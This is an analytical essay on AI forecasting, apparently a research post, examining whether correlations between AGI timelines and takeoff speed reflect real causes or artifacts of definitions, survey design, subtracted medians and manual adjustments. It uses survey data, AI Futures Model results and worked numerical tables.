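This method can produce a correlation opposite to the usual one, with an earlier milestone going with a slower takeoff. Someone who thinks that replacing all human coders would make coding only ten times as fast gets a date for the Automated Coder about five months earlier, but probably also expects a slower takeoff, because they think automation helps less. A shorter doubling time produces the usual correlation, with an earlier milestone and a faster takeoff. If the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of five, an uplift of 20 arrives after 15 months, and later speed-ups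 on the same trend also come sooner.

Estimates of the current uplift matter even more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. Reaching an uplift of 20 would take 44 months from 1.04, but only 13 months from 4. The starting value doesn't affect how long later doublings take, so disagreement about today's uplift adds variation to the timeline but not to takeoff, which weakens the correlation between them.

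The full model instead calculates the uplift at which AI becomes an Automated Coder from the rest of the model, rather than fixing it. METR's milestone of 99% automation also doesn't require a particular speed of research. In METR's sample runs, software improves very fast but less than exponentially, and most runs still reach the milestone. If the milestone had required the percentage growth rate of software to keep rising, AI might never have reached it in those runs.

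### "Dropped into present day"

A speed-up has to be measured against a baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a company's research speed with that of the same company without any AI developed after 2024. If they instead compared each year with the year before, steady progress at ten times the human pace would eventually count as no speed-up.

The AI Futures Project's newer definitions measure a future AI as if it were placed in the present day, which keeps the baseline fixed. An Automated Coder, working alone with 5% of a company's computing power, must be as productive in that setting as the company's human coders would be without AI.

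Like the 2010 technology level in Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, this baseline keeps the threshold from rising as AI improves. Suppose AI working alone can do a quarter as much coding as today's human coders do without AI, and its output doubles each year. AI will match those coders in two years. If it instead had to match future coders, whose output grew by 50% a year thanks to AI tools, it would need 4.8 years. Faster AI progress would probably improve the tools faster too, so the threshold would depend on the trajectory. With a fixed baseline, the threshold is the same in simulation runs with fast and slow progress.

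The group's definition of superintelligence depends on the gap between the best human and the median professional, which could be wider in a large profession than in a small one. To keep the size of the profession from affecting the gap, the group also defines it as if everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, had trained for the task.

Some dependence remains. "Present day" presumably means the date of the forecast, and 5% of a company's computing power can do more each year, so the same definition may be slightly easier to meet in a later forecast. The date also depends on how much computing power the AI needs, because AI with the necessary skills can still miss the milestone by exceeding the limit. Faster research also brings every milestone closer, so a fixed baseline doesn't remove the real link between timelines and takeoff speed.

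The larger drawback is that nobody can send a future AI back to the present to test it. The group's everyday test, whether the leading company would fire its engineers rather than give up AI, is easier to check when the time comes. But it compares AI with the engineers of that time. If relying on AI had eroded some of their skills, the company would be more willing to fire them, and AI could pass the test sooner without being any better at coding.

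## Takeoff lengths computed from two separate dates

Forecasts often give dates for two milestones but not the time between them. Subtracting one date from the other to get a takeoff duration may produce an interval that none of the forecasters had in mind.

### The 69-year gap

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of those they contacted took part. The final paper came out in 2025.

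Respondents forecast human-level AI under one of two definitions. One group of 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the same standard as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Another group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

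The 69-year gap between the two dates does not measure the length of a takeoff. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Neither milestone is superintelligence. No respondent predicted a 69-year interval, because nobody answered both questions.

The gap between the two groups probably comes mostly from the questions, not from different views about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the researchers assigned questions at random, so each group is an unbiased sample of all the respondents. The researchers told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, but they told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to forecast the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver,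 and name another that they expected to be among the last automated.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggested that people might count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. Respondents' answers about which occupations would be automated last count somewhat against this, because they most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Grace and colleagues also suggested that some respondents forecast adoption despite the instructions. This is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

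How a question is asked affects the forecast even when the definition is the same. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while the other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Subtracting the first date from the second would give a takeoff length of 17 years, even though both dates are for HLMI.

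The date of 2116 is especially fragile. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents under the second method gave probabilities for full automation only up to 50 years ahead, and that their median answer for that year was 10%. For most of these respondents, the 50% date therefore comes from extending a curve fitted to their answers. Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two framings of one question and combines them into a single median of 2073. If he's right that they are the same question, the interval between them is zero.

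### Asking about the interval itself

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about the period after HLMI. Respondents assumed that HLMI existed and estimated how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and 30 years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%, so the typical respondent seems to expect AI to take more than two years, but probably less than 30, to reach that level.

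The team asked nearly identical questions in 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap (years) | Vastly better AI within 2 years of HLMI | Vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 10% | 60% |

The gap grew by 29 years and then shrank by 35, while researchers' answers to direct questions about what follows HLMI hardly changed. The median chance of a dramatic acceleration in technological progress also stayed the same in all three surveys, at 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30. Someone who used the gap to measure takeoff would instead have concluded that researchers changed their minds dramatically between 2022 and 2023.

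Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a broadly similar result in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, based on a survey from 2012 and 2013. The experts surveyed expected AI to reach superintelligence less than 30 years after it reached human level.

Direct questions give a duration, but their median answers can't show whether the people who expect HLMI soonest also expect the fastest takeoff. Checking this would require matching each person's HLMI date with their answer about the following years.

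Newer panels mostly report a single date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. For this panel, AGI means AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050. The panel also forecast when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, but the published highlights give only the AGI dates.

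A different group of 421 forecasters used the HLMI definition from Grace and colleagues' survey. The research group Epoch AI reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. HLMI is in most respects harder to reach than the panel's AGI, since it covers physical tasks and allows no extra cost. Subtracting the panel's AGI date from this group's HLMI date gives a takeoff of minus 20 years. The result is absurd because it combines one group's start date with another group's end date. The same mistake would have been much harder to notice if the result had been positive.

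Some researchers avoid subtracting one date from another by asking conditional questions. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted how much AI progress would accelerate after hypothetical test results. Because the question specifies the starting point, the forecasters don't need to agree on when it will happen.

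### Why medians don't subtract

Even if one person forecasts both milestones, the difference between the two medians may not equal their median forecast of takeoff length. Suppose there are three equally likely start dates and three equally likely end dates, and we pair them in two ways. All figures are in years.

| Start | End, first version | Takeoff duration | End, second version | Takeoff duration |
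|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 4 |

In both versions the median start is five years away and the median end is 12 years away, so subtraction gives a seven-year takeoff. Seven years is the true median length in the first version, but the true median in the second is four years. The correlation between start date and duration is +1 in the first version and −0.76 in the second. If a forecaster publishes only the two sets of dates, readers can't tell which version the forecaster believes.

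The difference between two mean dates does equal the mean takeoff length, which is seven years in both versions. But means are useless if some people think a milestone will never arrive. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. Among respondents who named years, Adamczewski found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Fewer than 1% of respondents answering "never" is enough to produce a mean that large.

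Subtracting dates at several percentiles causes another problem. In the next table, the 10% and 50% rows use figures from Grace and colleagues, and the 20% and 80% rows come from Adamczewski's reconstruction of their method.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
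| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 |

The rows describe scenarios with a quick takeoff after an early HLMI and an extremely slow one after a late HLMI only if the earliest starts go with the earliest ends, as in the first version above. Assuming this creates a positive correlation between start date and duration whenever the later milestone has the wider spread of dates. Turning the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of any two forecasts into "early", "middle" and "late" scenarios has the same effect.

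Two dates may also summarize forecasts in different ways. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the most likely year, the median date, and the date the group's model gives when every setting is at its median. These can differ significantly. In early 2026, several newspapers exaggerated how far the group's forecast had slipped by comparing its old most likely year, 2027, with its new model's output at median settings. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had already been 2028 when the group published *AI 2027*.

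A takeoff length computed by subtracting the most likely AGI year from the median ASI year would tend to be too long, because forecasts with a long tail of late dates usually have a median later than their most likely year.

### When the forecast window closes

The panel's median AGI date of 2050 counts only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% in which it doesn't moves the median to the date by which AGI has arrived in 62.5% of the futures that reach it before 2100 (0.5/0.8 = 0.625). Interpolating between the published 50% and 75% dates, 2050 and 2065, puts that date at about 2057. Subtracting 2050 from a superintelligence forecast with no such condition would therefore add roughly seven years to the computed takeoff length.

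A study's end date can create a correlation by leaving out long takeoffs that start late, as the cutoff in Davidson's forecasts can. Suppose a study counts only takeoffs that finish by 2100, about 74 years from now. Takeoff starts in 10, 30, 50 or 70 years and lasts 2, 20 or 40 years, with all 12 combinations equally likely.

| Takeoff starts in (years) | Durations that finish in time (years) | Average of these (years) |
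|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 20, 40 | 20.7 |
| 30 | 2, 20, 40 | 20.7 |
| 50 | 2, 20 | 11 |
| 70 | 2 | 2 |

Start date and duration are unrelated across the 12 combinations, but their correlation is −0.40 across the nine that finish in time. This looks like the effect of accumulated computing power that Kokotajlo worries about, but the example doesn't include computing power.

A window of about a year can have the same effect if takeoffs are short. Many current questions cover only events before 2028. If AI becomes a superhuman researcher in October 2027, it can reach top-expert level before 2028 only if that stage takes less than three months, whereas a January 2027 start leaves almost a year. Anyone who looks only at the cases that finish before 2028 will find shorter takeoffs after later starts.

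One remedy is to use only start dates early enough for a takeoff of any plausible length to finish. In the table, those start dates are 10 and 30 years, and their correlation with duration is zero. Another remedy is to keep the unfinished takeoffs and record that each lasts at least as long as the time remaining after it starts, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

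### Adjusting the dates by hand

Forecasters often adjust their models' results before publishing a final view, and these adjustments can also affect the correlation. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger predecessor of the Automated Coder, was 2030 in April 2025. Two versions of the group's model gave 2027 and 2028, but he allowed for the possibility that the model was flawed or left out important factors. He then added one year to get a median of 2031 for AGI, by which he meant TED-AI.

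Subtracting Lifland's two dates gives back the year he added. If he had applied the same rule to every possible start date, all his takeoffs would have lasted exactly one year. The covariance between duration and start date would be zero, and the correlation would be undefined because the duration never varies. Lifland probably didn't believe that takeoff would always last exactly a year. Adding a year to a median is a reasonable shortcut for estimating the AGI date, but it leaves out whatever he believed about how takeoff depends on timing.

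In January 2026 he adjusted both dates in a new model's forecast. His median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it didn't include AI automating hardware research or the wider economy. In August he adjusted the Automated Coder date again, citing unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data.

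Together, the January changes cut the gap between the medians by three years. Lifland's forecast therefore had a later start and a faster takeoff than the model's. If we treated him and the model as two forecasters, we would find a negative relationship between start date and takeoff length, even though he had a separate reason for each change.

The effect on the correlation within his own forecast depends on how he spread the changes across possible futures:

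- If he moved every start 1.5 years later and every end 1.5 years earlier, the correlation would stay the same, because adding a constant to a quantity doesn't change how it varies. But a two-year takeoff would become minus one year, so he can't have applied this rule everywhere.
- If he moved every start by the same amount and shortened every takeoff by the same percentage, the correlation would also stay the same, without any negative durations.
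- If he mainly shortened the long takeoffs, the covariance would probably shrink. This might fit his reasoning best, since automated hardware research has more time to make a difference in a long takeoff.

Brendan Halstead's August 2026 adjustments are easier to analyse because he described how he changed each simulation run. First, he capped the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in each run, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Like Lifland, he thought the model left out faster hardware progress, which would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

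The next table applies his caps to four invented runs in which later starts bring longer takeoffs. All figures are in years.

| Automated Coder arrives in | Takeoff with no cap | Ten-year cap | Five-year cap | Two-year cap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 9.25 |

The caps lower the correlation between start date and duration from 0.98 to 0.65. They shorten the longest takeoffs, which here follow the latest starts, and the random choice of cap adds variation in duration unrelated to the start date.

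Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff of six months. Real AI research has many more steps than the model, and he thought some might cause delays that even very fast takeoffs couldn't avoid. With this rule, a one-month takeoff becomes 2.25 months on average. If the shortest takeoffs follow the earliest starts, lengthening them also weakens the relationship between start date and takeoff length.

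Finally, he gave more weight to runs with later Automated Coder dates, because he thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident. This lowered the chance to 60%. Unlike moving two medians separately, reweighting keeps each start date paired with the takeoff that followed it, and the range of takeoffs for any given start date stays the same.

The average takeoff can still change. Suppose takeoff lasts one year on average if the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and four years if it arrives later. With the model's weights, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 years. With Halstead's weights, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 years. He would expect a longer takeoff only because he expects a later start, and the size of the change would depend on how strongly the model links takeoff length to the start date.

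## Links between timelines and takeoff that definitions do not create

Timelines and takeoff speed could still be correlated even if every forecaster used the same thresholds and paired each start date with its own end date, because the same real-world cause can affect both. Forecasters have argued for several such causes, some of which would link earlier AGI to a faster takeoff and others to a slower one. The direction often depends on what we hold fixed when we compare two futures.

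### Useful AI before AGI

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that slower takeoff means faster progress. He wrote that if takeoff is slow, "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner", because weaker systems are useful before superintelligence exists.

A 2022 post, *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, compares gradual and sudden takeoffs in which AGI is equally difficult to build. In a gradual takeoff, AI that falls short of AGI speeds up AI research. It also attracts money, talent and computing power, and people whose jobs it automates can go to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI isn't much use until it reaches some threshold, so people have to reach that threshold almost without its help. AGI therefore arrives sooner in the gradual takeoff.

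Suppose AGI takes 12 units of research. People do one unit a year on their own and two a year once they have useful AI. If AI becomes useful after 4 units, AGI arrives in year 8, four years after useful AI. If AI becomes useful only after 10 units, AGI arrives in year 11, one year after useful AI. AGI arrives three years earlier in the first case, which has the slower takeoff.

This link comes from the technology, not from how AGI is defined. AGI means 12 units in both cases, but its date still changes because it depends on the point at which AI starts to help researchers. Davidson's model has the same link, where for a fixed difficulty of AGI, full automation comes later when takeoff is shorter.

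The claim allows other combinations when difficulty varies. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard can expect a late AGI and a gradual takeoff, while someone who thinks explosive growth needs only modest abilities can expect a sudden takeoff soon.

### What to hold fixed

A commenter on the post reversed the result by assuming that AI half as difficult as AGI, rather than AGI itself, has the same initial date in both futures. If that date is eight years away, AGI follows almost at once in the sudden future, in year 8. In the gradual future, AGI would follow in year 12, but early AI speeds up research and brings it forward to year 10, still two years later than in the sudden future.

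The research example can produce either result. In the last pair of rows, the two futures differ in both the difficulty of AGI and the date of useful AI.

| What the two futures share | Takeoff | Units for useful AI | Units for AGI | Useful AI (year) | AGI (year) | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of AGI | Gradual | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of AGI | Sudden | 10 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
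| Date of useful AI | Gradual | 6 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Date of useful AI | Sudden | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Neither | Gradual | 6 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Neither | Sudden | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The last pair resembles an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of Yudkowsky's comments on the 2018 essay and a conversation that followed, he calls Christiano's phrasing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come further in the future. The impact comes "sooner" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, which depends on what someone believes about how AI scales. On the graph Yudkowsky considers correct, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the same height later.

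Yudkowsky is right that the two camps disagree about the difficulty of superintelligence as well as the speed of takeoff. But Christiano's claim can also be true, because he compares two futures in which superintelligence is equally difficult, while Yudkowsky compares the futures that the two camps actually expect. A survey of both camps could find that people who expect a slow takeoff also tend to expect superintelligence later, even if every respondent accepted the 2022 argument.

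Stefan Schubert offered a counterexample in the comments on the post. If AGI arrived tomorrow through a sudden takeoff, the timeline would be shorter than any gradual takeoff could produce. Another commenter replied that the two cases involve different levels of difficulty, because we already know enough to build AGI in the first but not in the second. This reply saves the claim, but the claim then can't be used to judge whether a sudden takeoff next year is likely.

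Specifying "all else being equal" wouldn't settle the matter either. A third commenter asked whether the phrase means the same total research effort, the same human research effort or the same rules for allocating resources. If total human and AI effort is the same in both futures, early AI can't add anything and the link disappears. If only human effort is the same, AI's contribution adds to it. If the allocation rules are the same, early profits bring in extra money as well.

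The best comparison depends on what we already know. Someone with good evidence about how much computing power AGI needs should hold difficulty fixed. But for some kinds of research, useful AI has already arrived, since Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast. That arrival date is the same in every future still possible, so a longer gap between useful AI and AGI now means a later AGI, as in the middle pair of rows. Christiano's link can still apply to abilities AI doesn't yet have, such as choosing experiments as well as the best researchers do.

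### How much early AI helps

The size of the link depends on how much early AI speeds up research. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, one of its authors estimated that AI was making software research 1.1 times as fast. If useful AI raised the pace in the example only to 1.1 units a year, the gradual takeoff would bring AGI forward by about six and a half months instead of three years. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were citing a private estimate that AI was making AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. More productive labour doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

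Extra investment may do little to bring AGI forward. One commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that it can't help if companies in the sudden future are already spending as much as they can use. Another doubted that fast progress would even bring in much revenue, because a company might not stop to sell a model that it expects to replace within months. Even without more money, though, AI could still speed up the research itself.

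Yudkowsky's deeper disagreement with Christiano is about whether the earlier systems will be useful at all. An AI with 95% of the technology of a transformative system might have far less than 10% of its impact. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it didn't supply slightly weaker nuclear power during that hour. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew at a fifth of its speed.

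Christiano's basic argument in *Arguments about fast takeoff* is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He thinks history supports this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Since he wrote it, models that fall well short of replacing AI researchers have started to speed up some of their work, which gives some support to his argument as it applies to research. This doesn't show that they will help enough to move the date of AGI by years.

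### Shared causes in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model links timelines and takeoff in the opposite direction, so earlier milestones go with faster takeoff. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff speed with b. A value below 1 means that each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last when only research taste (AI's judgement about experiments) improves.

At the model's median settings, b is about 1.2, so if the first doubling took 12 months, the first four would take more than five years. With the earlier *AI 2027* model's value of about 0.7, they would take two and a half years. In the December 2025 model, 38% of runs had a b below 1, but only 17% had one below 0.7. Among the runs that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a b below 0.7.

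Learning that the superhuman coder arrived in 2027 would therefore raise the odds of such an aggressive b by a factor of about 2.6, but there would still be a 65% chance of a less aggressive b.

Because b isn't the time between two milestones, the correlation can't come from a date that appears on both sides of the comparison. The superhuman coder also has the same definition in every run. But that doesn't show how much of the correlation the forecasters assumed rather than discovered.

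Some of the correlation between timelines and takeoff speed follows from the model's structure. The value of b depends partly on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. If they get harder to find only slowly, research goes faster both before and after AI automates all coding.

The rest comes from the settings the forecasters chose to correlate, which control how quickly AI improves at coding and research taste. In a simplified model of how the two sources combine, the timeline depends on the strength of automation and progress in coding, takeoff depends on the strength of automation and progress in taste, and all three factors vary equally.

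| Shared effect of automation | Correlation set between coding and taste | Resulting correlation between timeline and takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A reader who saw only the 0.8 couldn't tell how much of it came from the first source. The figures of 17% and 35% also combine both sources.

An assumed correlation can still be real. Coding and research taste might both depend on AI's general ability. Or they might be two ends of one skill that runs from small tasks to large ones, as a commenter suggests under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the group's announcement with readers' replies. Brendan Halstead reasoned this way in August 2026. Preliminary tests had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and he took this as a sign that human-level coding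 was closer too. The same result then moves the timeline and the takeoff in the same direction. But this depends on his judgement that the skills go together, which more runs of the simulation wouldn't test.

The Automated Coder's date and the length of takeoff also depend most on different settings. The date depends heavily on how AI's time horizon grows, which is the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to METR, one setting for this growth could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Much of the uncertainty about each number therefore has little direct effect on the other, which helps explain why b is so uncertain even if the Automated Coder arrives in 2027.

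Later changes to the model may have weakened the correlation. In August 2026 the group began to simulate the training a company must do before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The runs with the earliest superhuman coders had produced a disproportionate share of those takeoffs, so they probably slowed the most. The 17% and 35% figures predate this change.

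### When computing power grows more slowly

Readers found another link by experimenting with the model. One of them changed how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, a setting that should matter only before the Automated Coder milestone. Takeoff to superintelligence lasted 2.7 years when doublings got steadily easier and over four years when they were all equally hard.

One of the model's developers guessed that takeoff was slower only because it started later, when computing power was growing more slowly. He tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in several ways.

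| Change to the model | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get easier much more slowly | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling takes 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Highest time-horizon requirement, and doublings get easier more slowly | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| As above, and current doubling takes 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

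When the Automated Coder arrived around 2040, takeoff lasted about four years, almost regardless of what had delayed it. The author later added that these settings also change how gradually AI automates coding, which could affect takeoff too, but he still guessed that slower growth in computing power mattered more.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he expects growth in computing power and in the research workforce to slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived by then. That would delay AGI further and also slow the takeoff that follows. If takeoff needed a hundredfold increase in computing power, it would last 4.2 years if computing power tripled every year and 6.6 years if it doubled.

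This is a real link between later AGI and slower takeoff. It matters when we compare AGI in 2028 with AGI in 2040, but it probably matters little between 2027 and 2028, because the growth of computing power would hardly have changed.

### When computing power piles up

Kokotajlo, by contrast, worries that takeoff could be faster if AGI arrives late, because more computing power will have accumulated by then. He reasons in part that the first methods to reach the threshold will probably use computing power inefficiently, so better methods could then get far more out of the same chips.

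Whether a later AGI means a faster takeoff depends on why AGI is late. Suppose computing power starts at 1 unit and triples every year, and superintelligence needs 81 times as much as AGI. If AGI is late because it needs more computing power, superintelligence needs more too, and the gap between them is always four years. But if AGI needs only 9 units and is late because nobody has had the right idea, computing power keeps growing during the wait. Superintelligence becomes possible in year 6 if somebody has had the idea by then.

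| AGI arrives (year) | Takeoff if AGI was waiting for computing power (years) | Takeoff if AGI was waiting for an idea (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |

The last column gives a correlation of −1. The thresholds stay fixed, so changes in definition do not cause this correlation. However, the dates look just like those of forecasters who agree about superintelligence but disagree about what to call AGI.

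The experiments with the AI Futures Model don't test Kokotajlo's argument. The author who ran them says the settings he changed only determine how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. So when the Automated Coder arrives late in those runs, it is because it needs more effective compute, as in the middle column, not because an idea is missing.

Late AGI can also come with a fast takeoff without any unused computing power. A commenter under *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagines that AI becomes transformative with 3 × 10³³ calculations of training and superintelligent with 10³⁴. Both requirements are enormous, so the timeline is long. But the requirement for superintelligence is only about three times larger, and AI might reach the two a year apart. This fits the rule of thumb in Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report that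 takeoff time is roughly the distance between two milestones divided by average speed, because that distance can be short even if both milestones are far away.

### OpenAI's preferred combination

In 2023, OpenAI preferred short timelines and slow takeoff, partly because it thought an early AGI would leave a smaller compute overhang. In the full passage, which *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, OpenAI also suggested that short timelines make coordination easier.

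One commenter questioned the overhang argument. If AGI arrives very soon, companies will have built it before pushing spending on computing power to the limit, so they'll have plenty of room to scale it up. On this view, an early AGI has the largest overhang. Another commenter thought Altman instead meant that after a ten-year delay, computers would have improved so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

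If AI reaches a milestone early, companies could still buy much more computing power, but there would have been fewer of the improvements that make it cheap and plentiful. Companies would also need time to build or rent the extra chips, which would limit how suddenly they could scale up.

What happens during the wait also matters. The same discussion distinguishes ten years of steady work on AGI from a ten-year halt followed by a quick success. Both are ten-year timelines, but during the halt nobody uses the growing supply of computing power to build better AI. The resulting overhang is a reason to be careful about halting research while chips keep improving, but it isn't evidence that a late AGI always brings a fast takeoff.

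The argument about coordination doesn't depend on computing power. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk, and that more labs would make it harder to agree on slowing down during takeoff. Later events partly support this argument, since by August 2026 the best Chinese models were only about four months behind the leaders on one index of benchmarks. But hurrying can also harm coordination. A commenter on OpenAI's passage thought releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and intensified the race. Another found it odd for someone worried about a compute overhang to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of chips.

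Even if early AGI does bring a slower takeoff, hurrying means losing time before takeoff begins. A commenter on the safest-path essay guesses that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later, because chips keep improving in the meantime. Hurrying would do the reverse, losing six months before takeoff and gaining three during it. That is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month before it. Another commenter thinks it is ten times as valuable for AI safety research, which would make hurrying worthwhile for that purpose. A third objects that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries might shorten the timeline without slowing takeoff.

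A weak definition of AGI can produce OpenAI's combination without any of these causes. Suppose AI can do many office tasks in year 2, becomes generally smarter than humans in year 5 and reaches superintelligence in year 6. A timeline counts as short if it is under three years, and a takeoff counts as slow if it lasts more than two years.

| What "AGI" means | Timeline (years) | Takeoff duration (years) | Combination |
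|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do many office tasks | 2 | 4 | Short timeline, slow takeoff |
| AI that is generally smarter than humans | 5 | 1 | Long timeline, fast takeoff |

If some people use one meaning and some the other, their forecasts will seem to confirm that short timelines go with slow takeoff, even though they all expect the same events.

OpenAI's 2023 essay used the stricter meaning, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". By December 2025, Altman said that AGI had already gone "whooshing by". By that account, AGI arrived within three years of the essay and takeoff has so far lasted about a year, so OpenAI could say that it got the short timeline and is avoiding the fastest takeoffs. But the essay favoured a slow takeoff because it would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt. Calling an earlier system AGI doesn't give people any more time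 to work with the more powerful ones.

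## Tests that separate real coupling from artifacts

Suppose four people forecast AI. Ann and Ben expect a fast trajectory, while Carl and Dana expect a slow one. Ann and Carl use "AGI" for a weak milestone, and Ben and Dana use it for a strict one. All four mean the same thing by ASI.

| Forecaster | Weak AGI (year) | Strict AGI (year) | ASI (year) | Own meaning of "AGI" | Reported timeline (years) | Reported takeoff (years) |
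|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 5 | Weak | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 | Strict | 4 | 1 |
| Carl | 4 | 8 | 10 | Weak | 4 | 6 |
| Dana | 4 | 8 | 10 | Strict | 8 | 2 |

The correlation between reported AGI timelines and takeoff lengths is about −0.25, so earlier AGI seems to go with a slightly slower takeoff. If we replace the AGI date with the ASI date, the correlation is about +0.53. Neither number reflects what these people believe. Some expect everything to take a certain time, and the others expect everything to take exactly twice as long. The first correlation is negative because people mean different things by "AGI". Those differences don't affect the ASI date, but that date includes the takeoff, which pushes the second correlation up.

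Seven tests can help to show how much of a correlation comes from definitions. They need different data, and each can fail.

### Use the same thresholds for everyone

The simplest test is to write down a set of milestones, ask every forecaster to date all of them, and calculate the correlation from those dates. If we use weak AGI for everyone, Ann and Ben have a timeline of two years and a takeoff of three, while Carl and Dana have four and six. With strict AGI, the pairs are four and one, and eight and two. The correlation is +1 either way, so the −0.25 came from the labels. (With only two distinct points, a correlation can only be +1, −1 or undefined, so the sign matters here but the size doesn't. A real test needs many forecasts.)

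The test works less well if people interpret a shared definition differently or have to guess what would satisfy it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters all define the Automated Coder the same way, but they also estimate the time horizon an AI would need to qualify. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of this requirement from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

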